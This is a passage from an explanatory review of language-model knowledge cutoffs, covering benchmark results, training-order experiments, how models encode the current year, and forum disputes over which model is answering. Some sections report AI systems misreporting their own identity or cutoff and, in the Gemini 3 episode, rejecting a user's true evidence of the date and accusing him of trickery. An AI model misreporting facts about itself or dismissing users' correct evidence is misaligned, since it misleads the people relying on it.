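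The detected dates aren't exact either. The newer leaderboard puts the drop for GPT-OSS-120B a month earlier than the paper does, and the drop for the smaller GPT-OSS model two months later. Guesses and marking errors add noise. A version of Mistral Small with extra pretraining got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

### What can cause a drop

Claude Sonnet 4 has two drops almost two years apart. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its first pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of later text. Their refusal rates allow a closer look:

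| Period | Average score | Refused | Average on questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1 |

The last column is the average score divided by the share of questions the model answered, assuming that a refusal scores zero. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered, it was just as accurate after February 2023 as before, so the whole first drop comes from extra refusals. Perhaps the model knew fewer of the later events and recognised this, or perhaps post-training made it more cautious about anything recent. Repeating the questions with an instruction to guess would help separate these explanations. GPT-OSS-120B did worse even on the questions it answered, where its average fell from about 0.77 to 0.28.

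Post-training alone can move a detected cutoff by months. NVIDIA made Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B by further post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so the two models share their pretraining. On the leaderboard, Llama's last drop is in September 2023, while Nemotron's only drop is in February 2023. For April 2023, Llama averaged 0.74 and Nemotron 0.17.

In the paper's comparison of cutoffs, 14 of the 35 models have a drop in February 2023. These models come from nine developers, who are unlikely to have all finished a round of pretraining at the same time. Harder questions seem to be part of the reason so many drops fall in that month. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no detected drop then, but its average fell from 1.46 in February 2023 to 0.68 in March and was back at 1.36 in May. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar dip. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly dipped, so the questions were answerable.

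A hard month doesn't explain why many weaker models stayed at a lower level afterwards. Developers draw on the same crawls, so these models may share a gap in their data. Cheng and colleagues mention that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from its recent crawls because of copyright concerns, and other publishers' articles may also have become harder to collect. This is a guess, but some shared cause seems more likely than nine separate decisions.

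The measured end of a model's knowledge can also depend on its size. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights). The larger model's last drop is in May 2024, and the smaller one's is in January. The smaller model may have been trained on the same text but retained less of what appeared only a few times. In the perplexity tests, by contrast, small and large models from the same family had the same effective cutoff.

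A detected drop is therefore good evidence that the model becomes less useful for news after that date, but much weaker evidence about when the training data end, particularly if refusals rise at the same time.

### Thin knowledge of the final months

The table follows three of the newer models on the leaderboard up to and past their declared cutoffs. With about 30 questions a month, single figures are noisy, but the pattern before the declared cutoff is clear:

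| Month | GPT-5 (declared September 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (declared January 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (declared August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months before | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| 6 months before | 1.64 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 months before | 1.86 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 2 months before | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| Month of the cutoff | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2 months after | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of the news remained strong until shortly before the cutoff. GPT-5's declined over about four months, and Claude Opus 4.5's was mostly gone half a year before the cutoff. Some of Opus 4.5's zero scores could be refusals to answer.

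One reason is the delay in coverage described earlier, which affects news as well as releases. Repeated crawls add to the imbalance. If a developer uses one crawl a month for two years, a page that was online from the start can appear in all 24, while a page from the final month can appear in only one. Cheng and colleagues found that removing duplicates, which should correct this, often doesn't work.

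Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models, acknowledging that their knowledge can be less reliable for the most recent part of their training data. The training data cutoff is when the data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the reliable cutoff as the date up to which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists a training cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap is six months, compared with only two for Claude Opus 4.1.

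Even the reliable date may overstate how recent a model's knowledge is on some subjects. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the list of cutoffs on the personal website gives May 2025 as the reliable date. But the model's average score on news questions had fallen to 1.09 for January 2025 and was 0.14 for May.

Anthropic declares June 2026 for both of Claude Fable 5.1's dates and released the model on 1 September. If the model's knowledge is as good for June as for earlier months, it does not fade as it did in GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. LLMLagBench can't check this yet because its latest questions are from October 2025. For the same reason, it can't check Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, for which Anthropic also declares June 2026.

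A recently released model can have outdated knowledge. According to the same list, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 with a declared cutoff of January 2025. Without search, that model shouldn't know of NumPy 2.2.5, which was already a year old when the model came out.

### From news and Wikipedia to software releases

News events are close to the best case for a model. An average of ten outlets covered each story that Pęzik and colleagues selected, most presumably within days. A bug-fix release of a small library gets far less coverage, and mentions build up slowly as other projects adopt it. A model's effective cutoff is probably earlier for such libraries than for news.

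A model's knowledge of software could also end later than its knowledge of news. Developers combine training data from separate sources, each with its own end date. RedPajamas, for example, mixes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia with older crawls. A company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to add recent code and documentation late in training, and a cutoff measured on news would not reflect those additions.

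Questions about the latest version are also difficult because a model can know about a change and still answer as if it had not happened. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested this with a reform that cut the number of Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025. At least 20 of the 67 models they probed knew about the reform. Asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Including a post-reform date in the question raised the share to as much as 100%.

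A test that used only the plain questions would have wrongly placed these models' cutoffs before July 2025. Researchers could make the same mistake if they dated a model's knowledge by asking for the newest release of each library. An old answer could mean that the model had never seen the new release, or that it had seen the old one far more often. LLMLagBench mostly avoids this problem because it asks about particular events, so there is no older answer for the model to give instead.

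evolveQA is probably the existing test closest in subject to software. It uses update notices from the cloud services AWS and Azure and from the World Health Organization. Phan and Nguyen report its finding that models often picked the current answer from a list of choices but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. This also suggests the models had knowledge they didn't use.

Applied to a library, the two methods would measure different things. Asking for details of individual releases, month by month, would show the latest release the model can describe correctly. Measuring perplexity on successive versions of the library's installation page would show which period's page the model predicts best, which may be closer to what it writes in code. If that period were much older than the latest release the model can describe, newer training data alone might not stop it from recommending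 outdated versions. PyPI's upload times and projects' public histories provide the dates for both tests.

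## Experiments on training order and the model's sense of the current year

A model can have a new fact in its weights and still answer with an old one, as the test on Vietnam's provinces showed. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured how out of date this makes a model's answers. It mainly studied Llama 2, an old Meta model with training data up to September 2022.

The researchers took Wikipedia tables that record something year by year and had GPT-4 turn them into 20,148 questions with no date in them. Each question had at least five different right answers between 2000 and 2023. The team scored replies by the words they shared with the right answer:

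F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the right answer)

If the right answer is "Emmanuel Macron", a reply of "Macron" scores 2 × 1 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Because the right answer changed over time, the team could score the same replies against the answers for different years and see which year fitted best. The best fit for Llama 2 was 2019, about three years before its training data ended.

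They then tried two ways to make the model answer as of 2022. One was a prompt that included five worked examples and ended "as of year 2022, the answer is". The other was fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, chosen set of text. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters).

| | Against 2022 answers | Against 2021 answers | Against the best-fitting year for each question |
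|---|---|---|---|
| No date given | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with 2022 and examples | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned towards 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62% but hardly changed the score in the last column, which counts answers that were right at any time. Among those answers, the model gave later ones more often.

The fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The test and training questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the 5,000 training questions were the ones whose 2022 answers Llama 2 already came closest to giving. When the researchers trained on answers from random years, the model's answers did not shift towards the present. The prompt, which changed no weights, did almost as well as the fine-tuning. So the model already contained some of the newer facts but was not giving them.

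Fine-tuning solved only part of the problem. A score of 27.9 is still low, and Llama 2 did best when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it towards 2019 and scored it on that year's answers. They suggest that the training text contained too little about the most recent years. Ordinary post-training did not help. Tülu 2, an assistant based on Llama 2, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, slightly below the original Llama 2.

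### Feeding a model its training data in date order

Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so a page from 2015 can come after one from 2022. They could instead put the text in date order, so that the model trains on the newest text last. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, using more than 7,000 questions about facts that change over time. The models trained in date order picked up the most recent facts, while those trained on shuffled text did best on older knowledge. The researchers also observed that models' factual knowledge often lags several years behind their newest training data, which agrees with the result for Llama 2.

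Training a model on data in date order can make it forget older material. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulates month-by-month training on 114 months of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. Models trained only on each new month's data forgot much of what came before, and mixing old data back in was essential to retain it. This forgetting would matter to programmers whose projects still run on old releases.

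The effect of training order is hard to isolate in web text because new crawls contain many old pages. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, used invented facts instead. (This Zhao is not the Zhao of *Set the Clock*.) They made up 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, spread over the years 2000 to 2024. Each person's birthday stayed the same, but their employer changed about ten times. They then trained small models, with 110 million to 682 million parameters, on the same records either in date order or shuffled, so that only the order differed.

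The models trained in date order did well on the period they had just seen and badly on the rest. On each new pass through the data, they learned and forgot facts from the same years again. The models trained on shuffled data could answer questions about any year in the training records, as long as the question named the year.

Zhao and Zhu's explanation is that a model learns to use the year only where the year helps it predict the text. In date order, two consecutive records about one person gave the same details about 99% of the time, so a model could predict the employer without looking at the year. After shuffling, the figure was about 20%. They measured the difference with a quantity from information theory:

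value of the year = lowest possible loss without the year − lowest possible loss with it

Within a stretch of date-ordered training, knowing the year reduced loss (the penalty for poor predictions) by at most 0.01 bits per record, compared with 0.69 bits in a shuffled stretch. Shuffling therefore pushes a model to connect facts with dates, but it does not make the newest fact the default.

The researchers got the best result by shuffling the records up to 2020 and keeping those from 2021 to 2024 in order. This was the only arrangement they tried that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present.

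They repeated the experiment with invented software tools. One training sentence, for example, gives the web address that version 8 of a fictional payments service uses. The questions were about details such as that address, not the number of the latest version. When the training data had older versions shuffled and recent ones in order, a model with 110 million parameters correctly answered 98% to 99% of questions about the latest version and kept its knowledge of the older ones.

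Zhao and Zhu also gave Gemma 2, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, extra training following this plan. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% before the extra training to 98% after it. The gain therefore combines the effect of the new records with the effect of their order.

Training in date order also reduced the number of steps needed for later corrections. To replace an old fact with a new one, the largest date-ordered model needed 49 training steps and the shuffled version needed 118 (both were trained without years in the text). Zhao and Zhu derive a rule that the number of steps is roughly the initial gap between the old answer and the new one, divided by the speed at which training closes it. The date-ordered model's gap was 1.10 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its initial speed was 2.40 times as high. The rule therefore predicts that it would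 need 1.10 ÷ 2.40, or 46%, as many steps, close to the measured 42%. The rule works less well for the smallest models trained with years in the text, where it predicts a reduction of about half but the measured reduction was only 27%.

These experiments are cleaner than real pretraining. Each invented person appeared 1,000 times per pass, always with the same six details, whereas a bug-fix release of a small library may appear only a handful of times, on undated pages.

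### Traces of training order inside a model

Even a model that gives outdated answers might contain some record of which facts it learned last. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a record in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless code, so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on each group in turn.

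They then asked the model a new question about each person and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish people in the first group from people in the sixth. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on people it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. With more natural names and more varied sentences, accuracy was about 80%. Probes were less accurate at distinguishing groups that were closer together in the sequence.

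In a simpler version of the experiment with two groups, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to identify which of the two training stages a code came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on codes left out of that fine-tuning. The researchers don't claim that a model uses this information in ordinary conversation.

The signal reflects the order of training rather than the age of the facts. All six groups mixed people from different periods, and one example answer is "1st century BC". When the researchers trained again on an earlier group, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five also made it look more recent. A widely copied old release could therefore look newer than a recent one that appeared once in the training data.

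Shuffling also weakens the signal. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. Ordinary pretraining mixes text from different dates from the start, and when Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned on mixed data from the start, the probe did no better than chance. The signal would be most likely to help with software versions if a developer added recent code late in training. The model might then retain some information about which releases were in that last batch, but the batch would probably also contain many old version numbers.

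### The year a model implies and the year it states

To give the latest version, a model also needs some idea of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two ways and found that the two measures depend on different stages of training and respond to different interventions.

The first measure is the current year implied by the verb tense a model predicts. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers tried every year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future verbs are more likely than the past ones. Other sentences, including some with the verb before the year, gave consistent results.

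The second measure is the year a model states when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the replies.

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, so researchers could trace where each implied year came from. The model was pretrained first on general web text and then, in a shorter second stage, on selected text. The implied year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage and 2023 or 2024 after the second. Counts of how often each year appears with each tense in the training text shifted in the same direction. The implied year changed little during post-training.

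The stated year was unreliable until post-training. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 gave an average year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After the first step of post-training, which used example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten.

To test whether the conversations were responsible, Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in them by a fixed amount, such as 200 years, and retrained the model. In all eight versions, the stated year moved by almost exactly the same amount. When they instead removed all examples containing years, the model consistently gave the year as 2021. So training on the conversations makes a model give one steady answer, and the years in them largely determine what that answer is.

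### How the causal tests work

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses, so the researchers tested what affects the output by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changed.

For the implied year, they ran the larger OLMo 2 on two sentences with different years, one calling for "was" and the other for "will". They copied a small part of the activations at the year from one run into the other. If that part carries the information, the verb should change to match the year it was copied from. They found such a part in layers 4 to 22, a single direction among thousands. Copying a random direction did not affect the verb, and they found no such direction in a model with random weights.

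The researchers also switched off parts of the model, a few layers at a time. For the implied year, the parts that mattered were mainly at the year itself and, in later layers, at the last word before the verb. For the stated year, no such pattern held across prompts. Rewording "Current year:" as "What is the current year?" changed which parts mattered, and the most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, whatever that word was.

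The evidence on the implied year is strong because the copying changed the verb in a predictable way. The evidence on the stated year is weaker because it rests on four wordings in one model, and failing to find a common mechanism doesn't prove there is none.

### Changing the year

Developers often put the date in the system prompt, so van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect. They told models "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. In a small OLMo 2 that had seen a similar line during post-training, the year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, while the year it implied matched in 1.7%. Without such lines in post-training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

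The 1.7% is six matches out of 351. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so all six matches were among those twelve target years, which are also the closest to real use. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the implied year was 2029, but when it gave 2041, the implied year was 2024. The result shows that the implied year is hard to change by a large amount, but it is much weaker evidence about shifts of a year or two.

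Larger and newer models also varied a lot:

| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters adjusted its verbs for more than half of the years, most of them far from the present. The separation between the two years is therefore stronger in some models than in others, and the headline figure comes from a small model. But the separation doesn't change steadily with model size, so the largest current models may still have the problem.

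Editing the weights could change either the implied year or the stated year, but not both together. Edits aimed at the implied year brought it within six years of each of the eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year made it match every target exactly, but the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

### Verb tense compared with perplexity

The implied year also gives an estimate of when a model's training data end. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the implied year with the known end of the data for 13 models tested straight after pretraining, and found an average error of 0.85 years. They report an average error of 2.71 years for the perplexity method of *Dated Data*, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best.

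Much of that difference arises because the perplexity method estimates the date of a model's Wikipedia data, while the study compares that estimate with the end date of the whole training set. Five of the 13 models were trained on the Pile. The method dates them to March 2020, which the study counts as six months too early because the Pile ends in September 2020. But the Pile's builders copied Wikipedia in March 2020, so the estimate is correct for the Wikipedia data. What the study counts as a four-year error for RedPajama is similar, since that model predicts Wikipedia articles from 2019 best.

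The study also counts an implied year as exact if it matches the right calendar year, but measures perplexity errors in months. Treating the perplexity dates as whole years too would reduce their average error to about 2.4 years. A version of the verb test that includes the month allows a fairer comparison. Its average error is 0.75 years, and more than half of that comes from one model, for which the test gave January 2029. Without that model, the average is under five months.

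Verb tense is a better guide than perplexity to when a model's training data end, but perplexity may better indicate how old the model's answers will be. For example, the smaller OLMo 2's data end in December 2023, and its verb tense implies that the year is 2023. However, it best predicts Wikipedia as it stood in October 2018.

The same study includes a small test similar to asking for the latest version of software. The researchers asked about 18 things that change from time to time, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, the most recent winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and the most recently appointed British prime minister. They worded each question three ways and counted an answer as current if it was right on any day of 2023. Before post-training, the two OLMo 2 models gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% of the time and an invented one 15%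 of the time.

So these models used grammar that fit the right year but answered with facts from years earlier. After post-training, they declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. These are small models, and larger ones would surely do better on the Olympics. But even a large model may have about as little information on a minor library as these models had on the Olympics.

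### How a stated year selects a fact

In *Set the Clock*, putting a year in the prompt improved the answers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examined how a year has that effect inside a model. In the paper's example, the correct continuation of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is changed to 2020, it is Juventus. The model has both clubs in its weights, and the year determines which one it should output.

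The researchers tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only facts that each model could already date correctly. They first blocked chosen words from receiving information from the year and tracked the probability of the right answer. The year affected the answer by two routes. The model combines the year with the name in its early and middle layers, and information from the year passes directly to the last word of the prompt from the middle layers onwards.

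To check the first route, Niwa and colleagues copied the model's activations at the player's name from the 2010 sentence into the 2020 sentence. The player's 2010 club became more likely and the 2020 club less likely, while the probabilities of the player's other clubs hardly changed. A general "2010" signal estimated from other people produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year had changed how the model represented that particular player.

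The two routes work side by side. In all four models, the effects measured with only one route open added up to within 7% of the effect with both open. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's influence. The route through the name mattered more for facts about offices that people held, and the direct route mattered more for facts about sports teams in all four models.

Word order also matters. These models process text from left to right, so information from the year can reach the name only if the year comes first. Niwa and colleagues put the year first in all their sentences and say that their findings apply only to that format. The years they used also ranged only from 2010 to 2020, well within the period covered by the training data.

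### What this implies for "what is the latest version?"

None of these experiments asked a model for the newest release of a real library, so applying their results to version numbers is an inference. The closest is Zhao and Zhu's test with invented tools.

The question "What is the latest version?" contains no year, so neither of the routes that Niwa and colleagues found can draw on it, and the model falls back on whatever pretraining made most likely. In Llama 2 and OLMo 2, that default was years behind the data. Such a default would produce outdated versions like those in PinTrace, although a model writing code may also have learned to prefer older releases for other reasons.

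Including a date in the question should help, but the choice of date may matter. "Which Ruby 2.7 release was newest in April 2023?" matches text that a model may have seen, such as the announcement of 2.7.8 on 30 March. If the question gives today's date and the model's training data ended months ago, there is no such text to match, and the model would have to work out that it should give the last release it has any record of. None of these studies tested that step. It is quite possible that naming the month in which the data end would bring out a newer version than naming today's date.

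A model that gives today's date correctly won't necessarily choose newer releases. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, the stated year changed easily, but the verbs mostly didn't. The verb results don't show which software versions a model would choose, either. The researchers didn't check whether a year in the system prompt changed the answers about Olympic hosts and prime ministers. In *Set the Clock*, a year placed right beside the question did change the facts that Llama 2 gave.

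Version numbers, unlike football clubs, come in order, so a model could also list the releases it remembers and pick the highest without needing a date. This works within one series but not always across a whole project, because maintainers keep releasing fixes for old series after a new one has started. For example, Ruby 2.7.8 and 3.2.2 came out together.

OLMo 2 would be a good model for testing this, since its training data are public. Researchers could search the data for releases of a few hundred libraries and note the newest one that appears for each. They could then ask the model for each library's latest version, once with no date, once with the month in which the data end, and once with today's date. If the model names the newest release in the data only when the question includes a date, it has learned that release but doesn't give it by default, and better prompts or a little fine-tuning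 might be enough to fix this. If the model never names it, it probably didn't learn the release well enough to recall it, and would need more training text about it or a way to look it up.

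## What models say about their own version, cutoff and confidence

When a coding assistant keeps writing outdated code, some users suspect that it runs on an old model. If they ask the model, its answer often seems to confirm the suspicion.

### Users who suspected a switch

In *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user selected three models in the chat on the company's documentation site, questioned them and posted these results:

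| Model selected | Model the user believed had answered | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cutoff of April 2024 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-4.1 | Cutoff of June 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Replies like an older model's |

The user accused Cursor of quietly giving customers older models than the ones they had chosen. Cursor's staff replied that the company forwards each request to the selected model and that asking a model for its name through an API doesn't produce correct answers.

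Tests that other users ran without Cursor supported the staff's account. One user queried Claude Haiku 4.5 through a chat program that sent requests straight to Anthropic, and the reply named the model as Sonnet 3.5. Another queried Sonnet 4.5 through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, and also got 3.5 as the answer.

In a December 2025 thread, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, a user made a more careful case. The user wrote that in about two chats out of ten, the model's reasoning listed no Claude newer than 3.5 Sonnet, although the system prompt named Sonnet 4.5, and that the code in those chats was also worse. Staff asked for a request ID to look up what had happened. The user accepted that models can't reliably name themselves, but argued that they can reliably give their cutoff, so a model with a 2024 cutoff couldn't be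 Sonnet 4.5. Nobody posted a request ID before the thread closed.

A model's stated cutoff doesn't reliably identify it, and neither does its stated name. According to a reply in *Cursor Models Cutoff Date*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its cutoff as April 2023 in the API console, eighteen months before its documented cutoff. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, the same month that the Cursor user took as proof that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

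A post on Google's developer forum, *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, reports that every Claude model in Antigravity, Google's coding editor, gave April 2024 as its cutoff. One Claude reply stated that the results of the 2024 US election were past the cutoff, then gave the exact electoral vote, 312 to 226. A model whose data ended in April 2024 couldn't have produced those numbers without search, so unless search was used, the reply is evidence of a newer model that misreports its cutoff, although it doesn't show which one. The user then asked Gemini 3 Flash, which described a "broker" that sends requests to hidden models. Without access to Google's routing records, there is no reason to trust that answer more than Claude's.

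### What would settle a dispute

Request logs would show most directly which model wrote a response, but the companies hold them. In *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used* (Greg_Dogum), a user asked Google to label every response with the model that wrote it and to announce any fallback to another model. Google replied that Antigravity shows no such label.

Users can test a model's knowledge to check which version they are using. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on data up to July 2025, while the older models that users suspected they were getting have declared cutoffs of April and October 2024. With search off, a correct account of the November 2024 election would rule out both older models. A refusal would be weak evidence, since a newer model may wrongly treat the election as past its cutoff. A fair test therefore needs many questions and an instruction to answer even when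 unsure.

An odd answer is weaker evidence of a switch the more often the genuine model gives it. Suppose the genuine Sonnet 4.5 names an older model in two chats out of ten, and the older model always does. The answer is then five times as likely if the model was switched, so someone who had put the chance of a switch at 1% should raise it to about 5%. If the genuine model also gives that answer every time, the answer is no evidence of a switch. Users can measure how often the genuine model gives it by repeatedly sending the same question, with the same system prompt, directly to the developer's API.

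A change in the cutoff a model reports can be a sign that the model itself has changed, even if the reported date is wrong. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude models the same questions every day. Sonnet 5 gave its cutoff as January 2026 on 23 days and as the end of August 2026 on six days. On those six days it also scored proposed reforms lower (3.41 on average against 3.67). On a day in the middle of that stretch, it went back to January 2026 and its comments returned to their usual length. The study concludes that a different model or configuration was probably running under the same name. The Cursor users had no record of the model's usual behaviour to compare with.

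### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model denied that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. When Karpathy tried to prove the date, it accused him of trickery. Once it had access to current information, it accepted the year and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

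A model with old training data and no date in its prompt will likely get the year wrong. The model's rejection of evidence is harder to explain. Post-training may have taught it to resist users who try to mislead it, and so to treat a true but surprising date as a trick, but the published accounts include no test of this.

Programmers see the same behaviour. A user in *Cursor AI not providing model I chose* complained that Claude treats current data as "the 'future'" and hard-codes dates to compensate. A hard-coded date is worse than a wrong answer in a chat because it stays in the program.

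### Why a model misidentifies itself

Four things about how developers make models help explain these answers, though the evidence for them varies.

1. *Pretraining comes before the release.* The web can't describe a model that nobody has announced. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026), who work with outside developers at Google DeepMind, write that "our models don't know about themselves when they're trained". This follows from the order of events and is hardly in doubt.
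2. *The training text describes earlier models.* Cursor's staff pointed out that every Anthropic model is called Claude and that Claude 4's data included information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older name is then a likely continuation of a sentence that starts "I am Claude". This is a good explanation of the answers on the forum, but nobody has traced a particular wrong answer to particular text.
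3. *Post-training conversations can contain old dates.* Van Adrichem and colleagues showed by experiment that the years in those conversations largely determine the current year a model states. Cutoffs may work the same way, but that is an inference. Several companies' models give GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff of autumn 2021 as their own, perhaps because their training data included ChatGPT's replies.
4. *The model has no log of its training to look up.* Its weights are the result of training, not a diary of it. The traces of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in a small model faded once the data were mixed.

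A system prompt can supply the missing name and cutoff, but a model's answers don't always reflect them. In *Model Discrepancy*, another Cursor thread, the prompt identified the model as Claude Sonnet 4, but the model replied that this was inaccurate because there was no Claude Sonnet 4 "as far as I know".

Earlier messages also affect which model a chatbot says it is. A user in *WTH, Bad Cursor! Wrong Model is Provided* switched models within one chat and found that the answer depended partly on the name already given there. The same user eventually got "xai/sonnet-4o-mini-flash-exp-v3.1", which combines pieces of model names from four companies and, like opencv-python 4.8.0, is a fabricated version.

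Models are better at naming their family than their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 through their APIs. They gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials (summed from the study's counts), but none gave its exact model name. Post-training may teach "Claude, made by Anthropic" well because that stays true from one release to the next, while a version number soon goes out of date.

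Models can misidentify even their own model family when pressed. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about a model's name, developer and country inside stories, puzzles and images, with up to three follow-ups. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of its conversations, while the rate was close to zero for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen.

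Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Their experiment can't confirm this, because ordinary web pages full of chatbot replies could have the same effect. Some prompts ask the model to work out an answer from a story, so the rates don't measure how often it would get a direct question wrong. But the large drops in these rates between versions suggest that developers can fix much of the problem.

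### Testing whether a model can predict its own errors

A model that gets its own name wrong may still be able to tell a reliable answer from a guess. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested for this ability in Anthropic's models of the time, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

In one test, researchers showed a model its own answer to a question, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". When they gave the largest model some worked examples, its probabilities roughly matched how often its answers were right. Showing it several of its other attempts at the question improved its judgement further.

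In another test, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its attempts would be right. If it would date Ruby 2.7.7 correctly in six attempts out of ten, the ideal prediction is 60%. A model trained this way on trivia could also separate some of the mathematics and coding questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its percentages were no longer accurate.

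When the researchers replaced an answer option with "none of the above", the models became less accurate and their probabilities less reliable. This weakness matters for software versions because a question about a release that never existed needs that kind of answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also cautioned that their trained model may have learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones it can answer itself. They compared two similarly capable models with different pretraining data and found that each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so the models did have a little knowledge specific to themselves.

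### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

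One signal was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones, across all four kinds of names. The unknown-name signal was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff, a case similar to a new software release.

The researchers then changed the signals to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smallest Gemma 2, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions. It even declined a question about a famous player. When they removed that signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name signal made it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

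These signals had little effect on what the models said about their knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the smallest model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the signals shifted its answer only slightly. A model's activations can therefore contain information about what it knows that is missing from its replies.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal that predicted errors before the model answered. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the signal distinguished them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The signal is useful but misses many errors.

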